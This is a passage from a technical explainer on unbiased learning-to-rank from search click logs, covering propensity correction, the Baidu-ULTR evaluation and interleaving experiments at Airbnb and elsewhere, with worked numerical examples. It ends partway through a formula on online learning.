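A user's behavior after a click can show whether the page was useful, but the evidence for using reading time this way is mixed. Joachims and colleagues cite studies in which reading time indicated interest in news stories and web pages. They also cite Kelly and Belkin, who found in 2004 that it did not indicate relevance in search because it varied too much between people and tasks. Someone who spends two minutes on a page could be reading a useful article or looking for a phone number. Fox and colleagues had more success in 2005 by combining several signals, including reading time and how the user left the results page. Reading time is therefore probably more useful as one of several inputs than as a label with a fixed threshold.

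A quick return to the results suggests that a page was worse than its summary implied. This may explain why, in the second phase, pairs from the rule that a later click beats an earlier one matched judgements of the pages 64.3% of the time but judgements of the summaries only 46.9% of the time. Joachims and colleagues suggest that a misleading summary attracts the first click, and the user then comes back and tries another result. The margins of error are about 15 points, so this is weak evidence.

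Abandonment means leaving the results without clicking anything. About 40% of the queries in the second phase got no clicks. Abandonment alone is ambiguous, because the user may have found the answer in a summary or given up. It is much more informative when the user then rewords the query and clicks a result. Joachims and colleagues assumed that such a user had seen and rejected the top two results of the first query, so the result clicked later should be preferred to both. These pairs matched judgements of the pages 84.5% of the time, more often than pairs from any of the rules for a single list.

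Follow-up searches can also reveal results that the first search missed. If someone searches for "oed", clicks nothing, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a result, that result is probably a good answer to "oed" too, even if the page never uses the abbreviation. When training compares that result with one from the first search, the ranker should score both for the same query. The researchers knew which searches had the same purpose because they had set the questions, but a live system has to infer this from clues such as shared words, similar results and the time between searches.

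### Rational users and uncertain estimates

*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) derives browsing behavior from the user's decision about whether inspecting another result is worth the effort. The user doesn't know how good the results are overall, so each one she inspects is both a possible choice and evidence about the rest. She stops when the best option so far exceeds her estimate of the list's average quality by a large enough margin, which depends on how far down the list she is. Her options include leaving for an alternative elsewhere.

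Suppose she expects an average quality of 5, has an alternative worth 5, and needs a margin of 1. For simplicity, ignore the model's adjustment for rank and assume that the first result moves her estimate halfway towards its own quality.

| Quality of the first result | New estimate of the list | Best option | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | Stop and take the result |
| 6 | 5.5 | 6 | 0.5 | Continue |
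| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Stop and use the alternative |

A user stops reading after an excellent or terrible result and continues after a mediocre one. In cascade models, by contrast, a better result can only make stopping more likely. Ma also describes a user who trusts the ranking so much that she would stop after the first result whatever it was. So reading depth and viewing time can't distinguish a satisfied user from a disappointed one without further evidence, such as a purchase.

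The model also predicts that click data will become less useful as the ranker improves. As the top result becomes more reliable, users look at fewer results below it, so the log contains less evidence that a lower result should be ranked higher.

Ma uses how far down the results a user reads as a training signal. If a user reached result 4, none of the first three results made her stop, which narrows how relevant they could have been even if she clicked nothing. Ma reports that, on public logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, this method produced rankings closer to expert judgements than comparable methods trained on clicks. However, the model assumes that inspecting a result reveals its full relevance, while real users often judge from a summary first.

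Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis kept the position-based model but estimated how uncertain its values are. An item with 1 click in 5 displays has the same click rate as one with 200 in 1,000, but its relevance is much less certain. Their neural network predicts a probability distribution for each item's relevance instead of a single number, and the model learns another distribution for each position's examination probability.

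Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis tested this on 100,000 simulated searches with five results each. The new model predicted held-out clicks better than the usual version, and its distributions for the examination probabilities were centred near the true values. The usual version underestimated those probabilities at the first three positions. But the simulated clicks followed the position-based model exactly, so the test does not show how well the method works under trust bias or cascade behaviour. The width of the distributions is also only a rough guide to uncertainty, because the training objective is highest when each distribution shrinks to a single point. The researchers acknowledge this, and recommend stopping training early and rewarding wider distributions.

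## Correcting clicks for where results were shown

Suppose a search engine shows two results, X and Y, 1,000 times each for the same query. X always appears at position 1, where every user examines it, and gets 200 clicks. Y always appears at position 3, where 40% of users examine it, and gets 120 clicks. X has the higher click rate, 0.20 to 0.12. But only about 400 users examined Y, so under the position-based model its relevance is 120/400 = 0.30, compared with 0.20 for X, and Y should rank higher.

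Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) makes this correction by dividing each click by the examination probability, or propensity, of its position. A click on Y then counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 clicks. The result depends on the propensity estimate. If position 3 is given a propensity of 0.6 instead of 0.4, X and Y tie at 0.20. Any higher estimate leaves Y wrongly ranked below X, as at 0.7, where Y's corrected relevance is only 0.17.

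### Why the correction is unbiased

The position-based model gives a click a probability of $\theta_k\zeta$, the examination probability of position $k$ times the result's relevance. Let $c$ be 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The average of the corrected click is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{c}{\theta_k}\right]=\frac{\theta_k\,\zeta}{\theta_k}=\zeta.$$

The examination probability cancels on average, so the estimate is unbiased. Each view of Y counts as either 0 or 2.5, and the average over many views approaches 0.30.

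Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, extended this argument from one result to a whole ranking. They measured a ranking by adding up the positions of its relevant results, so a lower total is better. A click log reveals only some of the relevant results, and the estimate for a new ranking is

$$\hat\Delta=\sum_{d\text{ clicked}}\frac{\text{position of }d\text{ in the new ranking}}{\theta_{k(d)}},$$

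where $k(d)$ is the position at which the user clicked $d$. A relevant result enters this sum with probability $\theta_{k(d)}$ and then has a weight of $1/\theta_{k(d)}$, so on average it contributes exactly its new position.

Suppose a new ranker has to put X and Y from the example in the top two positions. With X first, the corrected total is 200 × 1 + 120 × 2.5 × 2 = 800. With Y first, it is 120 × 2.5 × 1 + 200 × 2 = 700, which is better because it is lower. Without the correction, the totals are 440 and 520, so X would stay on top.

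The sum includes only clicked results, so nobody has to work out whether a user skipped a result or never saw it. IPS also doesn't need queries to recur, because it weights each click individually, whereas a click model usually needs many displays of the same result for the same query to estimate its relevance. IPS therefore suits email search, where hardly any query-document pair appears twice. But every relevant result must have some chance of being seen. If no user reaches position 30, no weight can recover the relevance of the result there.

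The correction can also work when some clicks are mistaken. Suppose users click 90% of the relevant results they examine and 10% of the irrelevant ones. The estimates for X and Y become 0.26 and 0.34 instead of 0.20 and 0.30, which are too high but in the right order. Joachims and colleagues proved that such noise does not change which ranker is best on average, as long as users click relevant results more often than irrelevant ones and the two rates are the same at every position.

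### The propensity-weighted ranking SVM

To train a ranker on these weighted clicks, Joachims and colleagues adapted the ranking SVM. Click $i$ is on result $d_i$, at a position with propensity $p_i$, and $e$ stands for any other candidate for the same query. Training minimises

$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2}+C\sum_{i}\sum_{e\neq d_i}\frac{\xi_{ie}}{p_i},\qquad \xi_{ie}=\max\bigl(0,\;1-w\cdot(\phi_{d_i}-\phi_e)\bigr).$$

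The only change to the penalty is the division by $p_i$. A clicked result's position in the new ranking is one plus the number of candidates that outscore it, and each of those candidates has a slack $\xi$ of at least 1. Apart from a constant, the weighted sum of slacks is therefore an upper bound on the IPS estimate.

Joachims's 2002 rule paired a clicked result only with skipped results above it, so every pair contradicted the displayed order. The weighted SVM pairs a clicked result with all the other candidates, often a few hundred, including those below it. A click on the top result therefore also produces training pairs, and the ranker no longer tends to reverse the displayed order.

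Joachims and colleagues first simulated clicks on Yahoo's graded data. The simulated users examined position $k$ with probability $1/k$ and clicked 10% of the irrelevant results they examined, so about a third of clicks were on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted SVM approached the quality of one trained on all the original labels. The unweighted SVM hardly improved, because extra clicks reduce random error but not bias.

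They then trained both versions on 21 days of real clicks, about 7,200, from a search engine for scientific articles. In a live test that mixed the two rankers' results, users favoured the weighted ranker on 95 queries and the unweighted one on 60, with 102 ties. Against the engine's hand-tuned ranker, the weighted one won on 87 queries and lost on 48, with 83 ties. Both differences were statistically significant. However, one small specialist engine is limited evidence for search in general.

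### Variance and clipping

Removing the bias makes the estimates noisier. The variance of one corrected view is $\zeta/\theta_k-\zeta^2$, which grows as the examination probability falls. After 1,000 views, the standard error is 0.013 for X and 0.026 for Y. If users always examined Y, its standard error would be 0.014.

Noise can overwhelm the estimate for results further down the list. Suppose a result Z also has a relevance of 0.30, but only 1% of users examine its position. In 1,000 views it gets three clicks on average, each with a weight of 100, so one click more or less changes its estimated relevance by 0.10.

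The usual remedy is clipping, which raises every propensity below a threshold $\tau$ to $\tau$. This limits the weight of a click to $1/\tau$.

| Threshold | Weight of a click on Z | Average estimate for Z | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.30 | 0.173 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.017 |
| 1 (no correction) | 1 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the estimate is ten times more stable but also ten times too low, and more data will not raise it. Clipping affects Y only if the threshold is above 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 gives Y a relevance of 0.24, still ahead of X, but any threshold above 0.6 puts X ahead again.

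In the Yahoo simulation, the unweighted SVM did better than the weighted one when there were few clicks, and clipping narrowed the gap. Joachims and colleagues chose the clipping threshold by testing several values on held-out clicks, but the held-out set was sometimes too small to show that no correction would have been best.

Overestimating small propensities is safer than underestimating them. In the simulation, overestimates still produced a better ranker than no correction, but underestimates could do harm. An overestimate leaves some position bias in the data, while an underestimate gives a few clicks from low positions far too much weight. In the opening example, underestimating the propensity of position 3 as 0.1 would make Y's estimated relevance 1.2, which is impossible for a probability.

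### Estimating the propensities

Multiplying every propensity by the same number does not change which ranking is best, so only the ratios between propensities matter. The most direct way to measure these ratios is to move results at random. If the same result gets 20 clicks per 100 searches at position 1 and 8 at position 3, the propensity of position 3 is 0.4 times that of position 1, because the result's relevance is the same at both positions. For seven days, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result on the scientific search engine with one at a random position among the first 21. The training data collected later needed no random changes.

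Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, measured how much such experiments worsened results for users of an email search and a file search at Google. Shuffling the top three email results lowered the mean reciprocal rank of the clicked result by 13.9%, and shuffling the top five files lowered it by 31.0%. Swapping only the first two results lowered it by 6.8% for email and 12.4% for files, and swaps further down had no significant effect. The propensities from swaps closely matched those from full shuffles, so there seems to be little reason to shuffle. Swapping neighbours gives only the ratio of propensities between adjacent positions, so the ratios have to be multiplied to compare positions further apart. If position 2 has 0.8 times the propensity of position 1, and position 3 has half that of position 2, then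 position 3 has 0.4 times that of position 1.

Logs sometimes contain the same document at several ranks for the same query, for instance because the company was testing two rankers. Comparing the document's click rates at those ranks then estimates the effect of position, as a swap would, without a new experiment. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, used three versions of this method, which compare neighbouring positions, every position with one fixed position, or all pairs of positions. The method assumes that changes in a document's rank are unrelated to its relevance to the user. If an engine moves a café's page to the top for people standing near the café, those people are also more likely to click it at any rank, so the comparison will exaggerate the effect of position.

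Expectation–maximisation (EM) estimates propensity and relevance together from ordinary clicks. It starts with a guess at both. For each view without a click, it computes how likely it is that the user examined the result anyway:

$$P(\text{examined}\mid\text{no click})=\frac{\theta_k(1-\zeta)}{1-\theta_k\zeta}.$$

With the true values for Y, this is 0.4 × 0.7 / 0.88 = 0.318. The algorithm then sets the new $\theta_k$ to the average of these probabilities over all views at position $k$, counting each clicked view as 1. For Y's 1,000 views, that is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.318 = 0.40, the value it started from, so the algorithm has converged. But it would also have stayed at a propensity of 0.60 and a relevance of 0.20, so EM also needs the same or similar results to appear at other positions.

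In email search, the same result seldom appears at several positions for the same query. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the separate relevance of each document with a function of its features, which they fitted with boosted trees. They could then estimate propensities from documents with similar features shown at different positions. They trained on about 4 million real queries per service and tested on clicks from the following week. In email search, correcting LambdaMART with EM propensities raised mean reciprocal rank by 1.95%, while correcting it with propensities from swaps raised it by 2.14%. In file search, the changes were only −0.07% and +0.15%. They weighted the test clicks by the swap propensities, and so assumed that these were right.

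The dual learning algorithm also estimates both quantities at once, but with ranking losses. Ai, Bi and colleagues, in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, noticed that the problem is symmetrical. A ranker needs to correct clicks for examination, and a propensity model needs to correct them for relevance. If users click a result at position 7 that the ranker considers poor, this is strong evidence that they look at position 7. Let $f_d$ be the softmax of the ranker's scores over the list and $g_k$ the softmax of the position scores. The two losses are

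$$L_{\text{ranker}}=-\sum_{d\text{ clicked}}\frac{g_1}{g_{k(d)}}\log f_d,\qquad L_{\text{propensity}}=-\sum_{d\text{ clicked}}\frac{f_{d_1}}{f_d}\log g_{k(d)},$$

where $d_1$ is the document at position 1. Each training step updates both models. Ai and colleagues argue that the pair converges to the best solution if each loss has a single optimum when the other model is fixed. That condition holds for the position scores but not in general for a deep neural ranker, which is what they used.

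In simulations on Yahoo's data, dual learning did about as well as correcting with propensities estimated from random shuffles, and nearly as well as training on the human labels. It also adapted when position bias changed, whereas the shuffle-based propensities went out of date. When position bias was weaker than it had been during the shuffles, correcting with the old propensities was worse than not correcting. Ai and colleagues also trained on 3.3 million real search sessions and tested on 100 queries graded by assessors. They report that dual learning beat rankers trained on the output of two click models. They could not run random shuffles on the live system, so they did not compare it with swap- or shuffle-based propensities in this test.

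A two-tower model is the most common method in industry. One neural network, the relevance tower, reads the features of the query and document. The other, the bias tower, reads the position and sometimes the device or the height of the result on the screen. Training adds their outputs to predict clicks:

$$P(\text{click})=\sigma(\theta_k+\gamma_{q,d}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\theta_k$ is now a score for the position instead of a probability. The live system drops the bias tower and sorts by the relevance tower alone.

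Adding scores affects clicks differently from multiplying probabilities. Suppose moving a result from position 1 to position 3 divides the odds of a click by four. A click probability of 0.5 at position 1 then falls to 0.2, which is 0.4 times its original value, but a probability of 0.9 falls only to 0.69. Under the position-based model, both would fall to 0.4 times their original values.

### Trust bias and doubly robust estimation

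IPS corrects only for whether users look at a result, not for trust bias, which affects what they click after looking. Let $\epsilon^+_k$ be the probability that a user who examines a relevant result at position $k$ clicks it, and $\epsilon^-_k$ the same for an irrelevant one. Then

$$P(\text{click})=\alpha_k\zeta+\beta_k,\qquad \alpha_k=\theta_k(\epsilon^+_k-\epsilon^-_k),\qquad \beta_k=\theta_k\epsilon^-_k.$$

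The affine correction, which Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke proposed in 2020, replaces $c/\theta_k$ with $(c-\beta_k)/\alpha_k$. It subtracts the clicks that even an irrelevant result would get, then rescales the rest.

For example, suppose that at position 1 users examine every result and click 95% of relevant results and 25% of irrelevant ones. At position 3 they examine 40% of results and click 90% of the relevant ones they see and 5% of the irrelevant ones. A result with relevance 0.30 at position 1 has a click rate of 0.46, and one with relevance 0.40 at position 3 has a click rate of 0.156. IPS gives 0.46 and 0.39, which ranks the less relevant result first. The affine correction gives (0.46 − 0.25)/0.70 = 0.30 and (0.156 − 0.02)/0.34 = 0.40.

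The price is a second unknown for every position. Unclicked results also matter now, since each one counts as $-\beta_k/\alpha_k$ instead of zero.

Doubly robust estimation combines IPS with a model's prediction of relevance, $\hat\zeta$. In the general form that Dudík, Langford and Li described in 2011, one starts from the prediction and uses the logged outcomes to correct its errors, weighted by inverse propensity. The average is right if either the prediction or the propensity is right. For clicks, this would require knowing whether the user examined each unclicked result. A version for click logs uses the examination probability instead:

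$$\hat\zeta+\frac{c-\theta_k\hat\zeta}{\max(\tau,\theta_k)}.$$

The numerator is the actual click minus the predicted click rate. When nothing is clipped, the prediction cancels and the formula reduces to IPS, so the benefit comes only with clipping. For Z, whose true relevance is 0.30, clipped IPS with a threshold of 0.1 averages 0.03. If a model predicts a relevance of 0.25, the doubly robust estimate averages 0.25 + (0.003 − 0.0025)/0.1 = 0.255, with the same standard error as clipped IPS if the prediction is fixed. Despite the name "doubly robust", a wrong examination probability still distorts the result even if the relevance prediction is perfect.

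### The Baidu test

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated clicks, which follow whatever model the researchers chose. In 2022, Zou and colleagues made a harder test possible by releasing Baidu-ULTR, a data set from the Chinese search engine Baidu. It has more than 1.2 billion logged search sessions, plus separate queries for which experts graded documents from 0 to 4. Zou and colleagues found that four common corrections did not clearly beat a model trained on raw clicks.

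Hager and colleagues found reasons to doubt this first result. All the original models scored below a random ordering of the graded documents. The IPS model used propensities built into a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's clicks. Placeholder entries, such as a box of related searches, made up over 20% of the documents. Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders, estimated the propensities from Baidu's data, and evaluated on 6,985 graded queries.

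In the first of two experiments, they trained small rerankers on about 1.8 million sessions, using fixed text features from a language model. In the second, they trained the language models themselves from scratch on a larger part of the data. The table gives the DCG of the top ten results, which is not normalised, so it can exceed 1.

| Loss | Correction | Small reranker | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
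| Pointwise | None | 7.546 | 7.251 |
| Pointwise | Two-tower | 7.639 | 7.456 |
| Pointwise | EM | 7.657 | – |
| Pointwise | IPS | 7.436 | 6.296 |
| Listwise (softmax) | None | 7.844 | 8.478 |
| Listwise (softmax) | IPS | 7.885 | 7.450 |
| Listwise (softmax) | Dual learning | 7.890 | 7.802 |
| LambdaRank | None | 8.233 | – |
| LambdaRank | Pairwise debiasing | 8.216 | – |

For the rerankers, changing the loss mattered much more than correcting the clicks. The best correction with the softmax loss added 0.046, while switching from softmax to LambdaRank without correction added 0.389. For the language models, the uncorrected listwise model did best, and both listwise corrections made it clearly worse. The reranker figures are averages over five runs, but Hager and colleagues trained only one language model per loss, with default settings, because each took four high-end processors about 46 hours.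 Some of the differences between the language models may therefore reflect chance or poor tuning.

All the pointwise corrections they tested did predict held-out clicks better than the uncorrected reranker, including IPS, whose ranking was worse on two of the three sets of features. A model that accounts for position will predict clicks better even if it has learned nothing new about relevance. Wang and colleagues found something similar in 2018 when they added position to the ranker as an ordinary feature. On file search, this predicted clicks better than EM did, but with the position feature removed, the ranking was 3.1% worse than with no correction.

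Surprisingly, the old word-matching formula BM25, with default settings and no training, scored 9.544, higher than every model trained on clicks. One set of click-trained rerankers used BM25 scores as an input, but the best of them scored only 7.810.

### Why the corrections failed

EM and the three methods based on repeated documents all found strong position bias among Baidu's users. This counts against the simplest of the several explanations Hager and colleagues consider, which is that these users have no position bias. Hager and colleagues treat the agreement as evidence that the estimates are sound, but three of the methods use the same click ratios, so it is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Hager and colleagues also acknowledge that documents probably changed position because of information about the search that the data set does not include, which could give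 those three estimates the same error.

Users may also behave in more complex ways than the position-based model allows, given the evidence for trust bias and the effect of neighbouring results, and the experiments corrected only for position. But this complexity does not explain why the correction helped so little here, because correcting for position alone still helped somewhat in earlier simulations with complex user behaviour.

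The difference between training and test data seems a better explanation, at least for BM25. The rankers learned from documents that Baidu had placed in its top ten, while the graded documents came from the top 1,000 candidates. Nearly every page in a top ten probably matches the query's words, so a ranker can learn little about word matching from clicks on those pages. Among 1,000 candidates, word matching separates many good pages from bad ones. Only 12.7% of the graded queries appeared in the reranking data. The difference between the datasets cannot be the whole explanation, since it was the same for the corrected and uncorrected models.

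Baidu's ranker is another possible cause. Hager and colleagues noticed that the models that did well also tended to agree with the order in which Baidu had displayed the results. Position bias favours that order, so a model that learns the order from raw clicks may benefit from the work Baidu's engineers had already done. Removing the bias could remove some of this useful information.

Finally, users and assessors may want different things. A user may click a page because of her location or an earlier search, neither of which the assessor sees. Testing this requires clicks and grades for the same queries, and the overlap in Baidu's data is small.

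The choice of measure may explain part of the conflict with earlier studies. The successful tests on the scientific search engine and in email search judged rankers by clicks, while the Baidu test used experts' grades. Ai and colleagues did use grades with real clicks, but they compared against click models. The Baidu results apply to one search engine, and Hager and colleagues stress that they do not refute the theory. They do show that a correction that is unbiased in theory may not improve rankings as graded by experts.

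### When two-tower models can separate position from relevance

Researchers also found that two-tower models got worse when their training clicks came from a better production ranker. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) examined two possible causes.

A model is identifiable if only one set of parameters fits the data. A two-tower model with a separate relevance score for each document is not identifiable if documents never change position. You can add any amount to the score of position 3 and subtract it from the relevance scores of the documents shown there without changing any predicted click rate.

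A document that appears at two positions removes this freedom between them, because its relevance score has to fit both click rates. A chain of such documents is enough to connect all positions, with one appearing at positions 1 and 2, another at 2 and 3, and so on. But if each document moves only within the top three or only within positions 4 to 10, the data do not determine the level of one group relative to the other.

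Hager and colleagues proved that similar documents can replace identical ones when the relevance tower works from features. Suppose documents with features $x_1$ and $x_2$ appear at positions $k$ and $k'$. If the relevance score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between features, the undetermined offsets $\Delta$ of the two positions can differ by at most

$$|\Delta_k-\Delta_{k'}|\le 2L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert.$$

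The ambiguity shrinks as the documents' features get closer. This favours a smooth model with few features, since documents described by many features are rarely close to each other.

The second cause is the logging policy, the ranker in service when users made the clicks. Hager and colleagues proved that the logging policy has no effect if the model is identifiable and can represent the true click probabilities exactly. Otherwise the model makes errors, and the logging policy determines how much each error counts. Suppose the production ranker puts recent news at the top because readers prefer it, but the new model has no feature for age. The top results then get more clicks than the new model predicts from their features, and training fits the excess as an effect of position, so the estimated position bias is too strong.

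They tested this with a million simulated sessions on a Microsoft collection. When the model matched the simulated users, it recovered the position bias, and models with features needed no swaps. They then made the model wrong in three ways: by fitting a linear model to nonlinear preferences, by removing 36 of the 136 features, and by having the production ranker sort by the experts' grades. In each case the estimates were wrong, and they got worse as the production ranker's order became less random. Some of the experiments that first reported the problem had also simulated a strong ranker by sorting on grades. Because the grades contain information that the features lack, those experiments probably exaggerated the problem.

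Their remedy weights each view by the inverse of how often that document appeared at that position for that query. If a document appeared at position 1 in 90 searches and at position 3 in 10, each view at position 3 gets nine times the weight of a view at position 1, so both positions count equally overall. IPS instead corrects for how often users examine a position. In the simulations, the weighting reduced the production ranker's influence whenever the rankings had some randomness. It had no effect when the order was fixed, and it did not correct errors caused by using the wrong model. Hager and colleagues therefore recommend correcting the model first, collecting some randomised data, and checking whether the model's click errors depend on where the production ranker placed the documents.

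This weighting has been tested only in simulation, as has Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis's 2026 model with uncertain propensities. Ma used real Baidu clicks to test the 2026 method that learns from how far users read. Because the loss and the features mattered so much in the Baidu test, Ma's reported gain is convincing only if the comparison includes plain BM25 and an uncorrected model with the same loss and features.

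## Comparing rankers on live users

A ranker that does well on logged clicks or graded queries may still disappoint users. Click logs don't show how users react to items that only the new ranker would put on the first page. The offline measure may also be a poor guide to what the company wants. At Airbnb, the accommodation booking site, an offline test takes one or two hours. But *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that these tests were too inaccurate for choosing between new rankers, and that NDCG was often inconsistent with the booking rate. OTTO's neural network showed no offline gain in NDCG for orders, yet it raised revenue in the live test.

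The standard live test is an A/B test. The site randomly assigns each user to the old or the new ranker, then compares an outcome such as the share of users who book. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance comes from the ranker.

A/B tests need a lot of traffic. Suppose 2% of users book, and the new ranker raises this to 2.02%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the site needs about 7.7 million users in each group. Detecting half the improvement takes four times as many. Airbnb's A/B tests take weeks because its users generally travel only twice a year and may search for days before booking, and because improvements get smaller as the ranker matures. If the new ranker is worse, everyone in its group gets worse results throughout the test.

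### Team-draft interleaving

Interleaving shows each user a single list mixed from both rankers and counts whose results they click. Joachims used an early version, balanced interleaving, in his 2002 test against Google. This method credits a click to the ranker that placed the result higher, which can be unfair when the lists are nearly the same. If one ranker returns a, b, c, d and the other returns b, c, d, a, three of the four results rank higher in the second list, so even random clicks favour the second ranker.

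Team-draft interleaving, which Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008), in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?*, tested alongside the older method, avoids this problem. It works like two captains choosing players for their teams:

1. Flip a coin to decide which ranker goes first in this round.
2. Take that ranker's highest result that is not yet in the mixed list, then do the same for the other ranker.
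3. Start a new round with a new coin flip, and continue until the list is full.
4. Credit each click to the ranker that supplied the result. The ranker with more clicks wins the query.

Suppose ranker X returns a, b, c, d, e, f and ranker Y returns b, e, a, g, h, c. The page has six slots, and three coin tosses put X first, then Y, then X.

| Position | Round | Result | Supplied by | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
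| 1 | 1 | a | X | |
| 2 | 1 | b | Y | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | e | Y | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | c | X | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | d | X | |
| 6 | 3 | g | Y | |

In round 2, Y adds e because b is already in the list, and X adds c because both a and b are already there. Y wins this query by two clicks to one. Over many queries, the coin gives each ranker the higher slot in a round equally often, so random clicks favour neither ranker.

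The test then counts the queries each ranker won and ignores ties. The propensity-weighted ranker won 95 and lost 60. If users had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time.

### Why interleaving needs less data

In an A/B test, most of the variation between users has nothing to do with ranking. Some visitors are only browsing, and others will book something whatever the order. Interleaving compares both rankers on the same user and the same query, so these differences largely cancel. If the better ranker wins with 52% of the users who show a preference, detecting this takes about 4,900 such users. If one visitor in 100 shows a preference by booking, the test needs about 490,000 visitors, compared with over 15 million in the A/B example. The saving depends on these assumptions, since a 1% rise in bookings need not correspond to a 52% win rate.

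Radlinski and his colleagues borrowed the idea of paired tests from sensory analysis, the field of Bradley's taste tests. They ran their experiments on the search engine of arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. To know in advance which ranker was better, they made arXiv's ranker worse in steps, for example by swapping two or four of the top results with lower ones. They then checked whether user behaviour revealed the correct order. None of eight ordinary measures, including clicks per query and abandonment, did so reliably with the data available, but both forms of interleaving did. Their main explanation, according to the blog post *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008), was that users find relative choices easier.

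In *Large-scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (2012), Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues extended the evidence to Bing and Yahoo. They compared interleaving with assessors' judgements and ordinary click measures, and found that it needed roughly ten to a hundred times less data than the click measures. They also made interleaving more sensitive by learning how much credit to give each click. Zhang and colleagues point out that the study did not examine whether interleaving agrees with A/B tests.

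*Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* describes a version of balanced interleaving that corrects the method's bias by reweighting clicks. Amazon compared this version with A/B tests over 10 experiments. It was 60 times as sensitive as the A/B tests, and its results correlated highly with theirs.

Airbnb needed a method that works with bookings, which are much rarer than clicks. Its version of team draft flips the coin once per search. When the next available result is the same in both lists, the system adds it without crediting either ranker. When the results differ, they form a pair, and a booking of either one counts as a win for the ranker it came from. A guest may see the same listing in several searches before booking it, so Airbnb credits the booking to every search in which the listing appeared during the experiment.

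Zhang and colleagues estimate that interleaving needs about 50 times less traffic than an A/B test. In one check, they used a deliberately bad ranker that moved a random listing to the top. The A/B test took weeks to produce a conclusive result, while interleaving detected the harm with one day's data from a fraction of the traffic.

Interleaving and A/B tests agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time (with a margin of error of about 14 points) across 29 rankers that went through both, and their estimated effects had a correlation of 0.6. Some disagreements may come from the A/B tests, which are noisy when effects are small. This level of agreement is good enough for choosing which rankers to test further, but not for launching one without an A/B test.

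### What interleaving misses

Interleaving breaks up each ranker's list, so it can't fairly test a ranker that chooses results to work together as a set. One new Airbnb ranker first sorted listings by their probability of being booked, then moved some of them to serve a second goal. It was meant to leave bookings unchanged, and it did in the A/B test. But interleaving showed a significant loss, because guests saw the rearranged listings next to more attractive ones from the old ranker. Rankers that diversify their results have the same problem. On Airbnb, mixing the lists could also disrupt the map, which displays the same results.

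Interleaving also can't measure long-term effects. Every user in the test sees results from both rankers, so a change in how often people return can't be traced to the new one. It doesn't directly measure the size of a gain either. Winning 55% of queries shows that users prefer a ranker, but not how much revenue it would add. A company can estimate this by comparing past interleaving results with past A/B results, but it needs to have run those A/B tests first.

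Zhang and colleagues also developed a method that leaves the list intact. As in an A/B test, each user sees results from only one ranker, but the system also computes the other ranker's list in the background. When the user books a listing, the system compares its positions in the two lists. If the ranker on display placed it higher, that ranker's gain is

$$g=1-\gamma^{\max(|r-r'|-\alpha,\,0)},$$

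where $r$ and $r'$ are the two positions, $\gamma$ sets how fast attention falls down the page, and $\alpha$ is a difference too small to matter. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=2$, a booked listing at position 3 in the visible list and position 10 in the hidden one gives a gain of $1-0.9^5=0.41$. The test compares the average gains of the two groups.

This measure needed about 100 times less traffic than an A/B test. The combined metric that Airbnb mainly uses needed about 15 times less, and had a correlation of 0.65 with A/B results over 30 experiments. The method handles rearranged lists better than interleaving. But it assumes that moving a booked listing up the page is an improvement. It can also be unfair when the rankers react to a user's recent behaviour, because the hidden ranker can then use clicks on the visible ranker's results.

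### Learning while serving users

Interleaving can also train a ranker directly. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) treats each comparison between two rankers as a duel. Its algorithm, dueling bandit gradient descent, makes a randomly changed copy of the current ranker's weights and interleaves the results of the two versions. If the changed version wins, the algorithm moves the current weights a small step toward it. Otherwise the weights stay the same.

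Suppose the current weights are 1.0 for word matching and 0.5 for links, and the changed version has 1.3 and 0.1. If users prefer the changed version, the weights move one-tenth of the way toward it, to 1.03 and 0.46. Most random changes don't help much, especially with hundreds of features, so users see many lists from rankers that are no better than the current one.

Yue and Joachims measured this as regret. For each of the two rankers in a duel, they took the probability that users would prefer the best possible ranker to it and subtracted one half. Total regret is the sum of these differences over all duels. They proved that total regret after $T$ duels grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, so the bound on average regret halves each time the number of duels rises sixteenfold. The proof assumes a single best set of weights, but *Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting* (Oosterhuis and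 de Rijke, 2019) showed that the proof's assumptions fail for common ranking models. For example, doubling all the weights of a linear ranker leaves every list unchanged, so no single set is best.

They had already proposed an alternative in *Differentiable Unbiased Online Learning to Rank* (2018). Their method, pairwise differentiable gradient descent, explores by varying the list instead of the ranker's weights. The system draws each list at random from the Plackett–Luce model, so higher-scoring documents usually come first. It then treats a clicked document as preferred to the unclicked ones above it and the first unclicked one below it, and adjusts the scores to make those preferences more likely.

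Position affects which preferences the clicks produce, so each pair gets a weight. Let $R$ be the displayed list and $R^*$ the same list with the two documents swapped. The weight is

$$\rho=\frac{P(R^*)}{P(R)+P(R^*)}.$$

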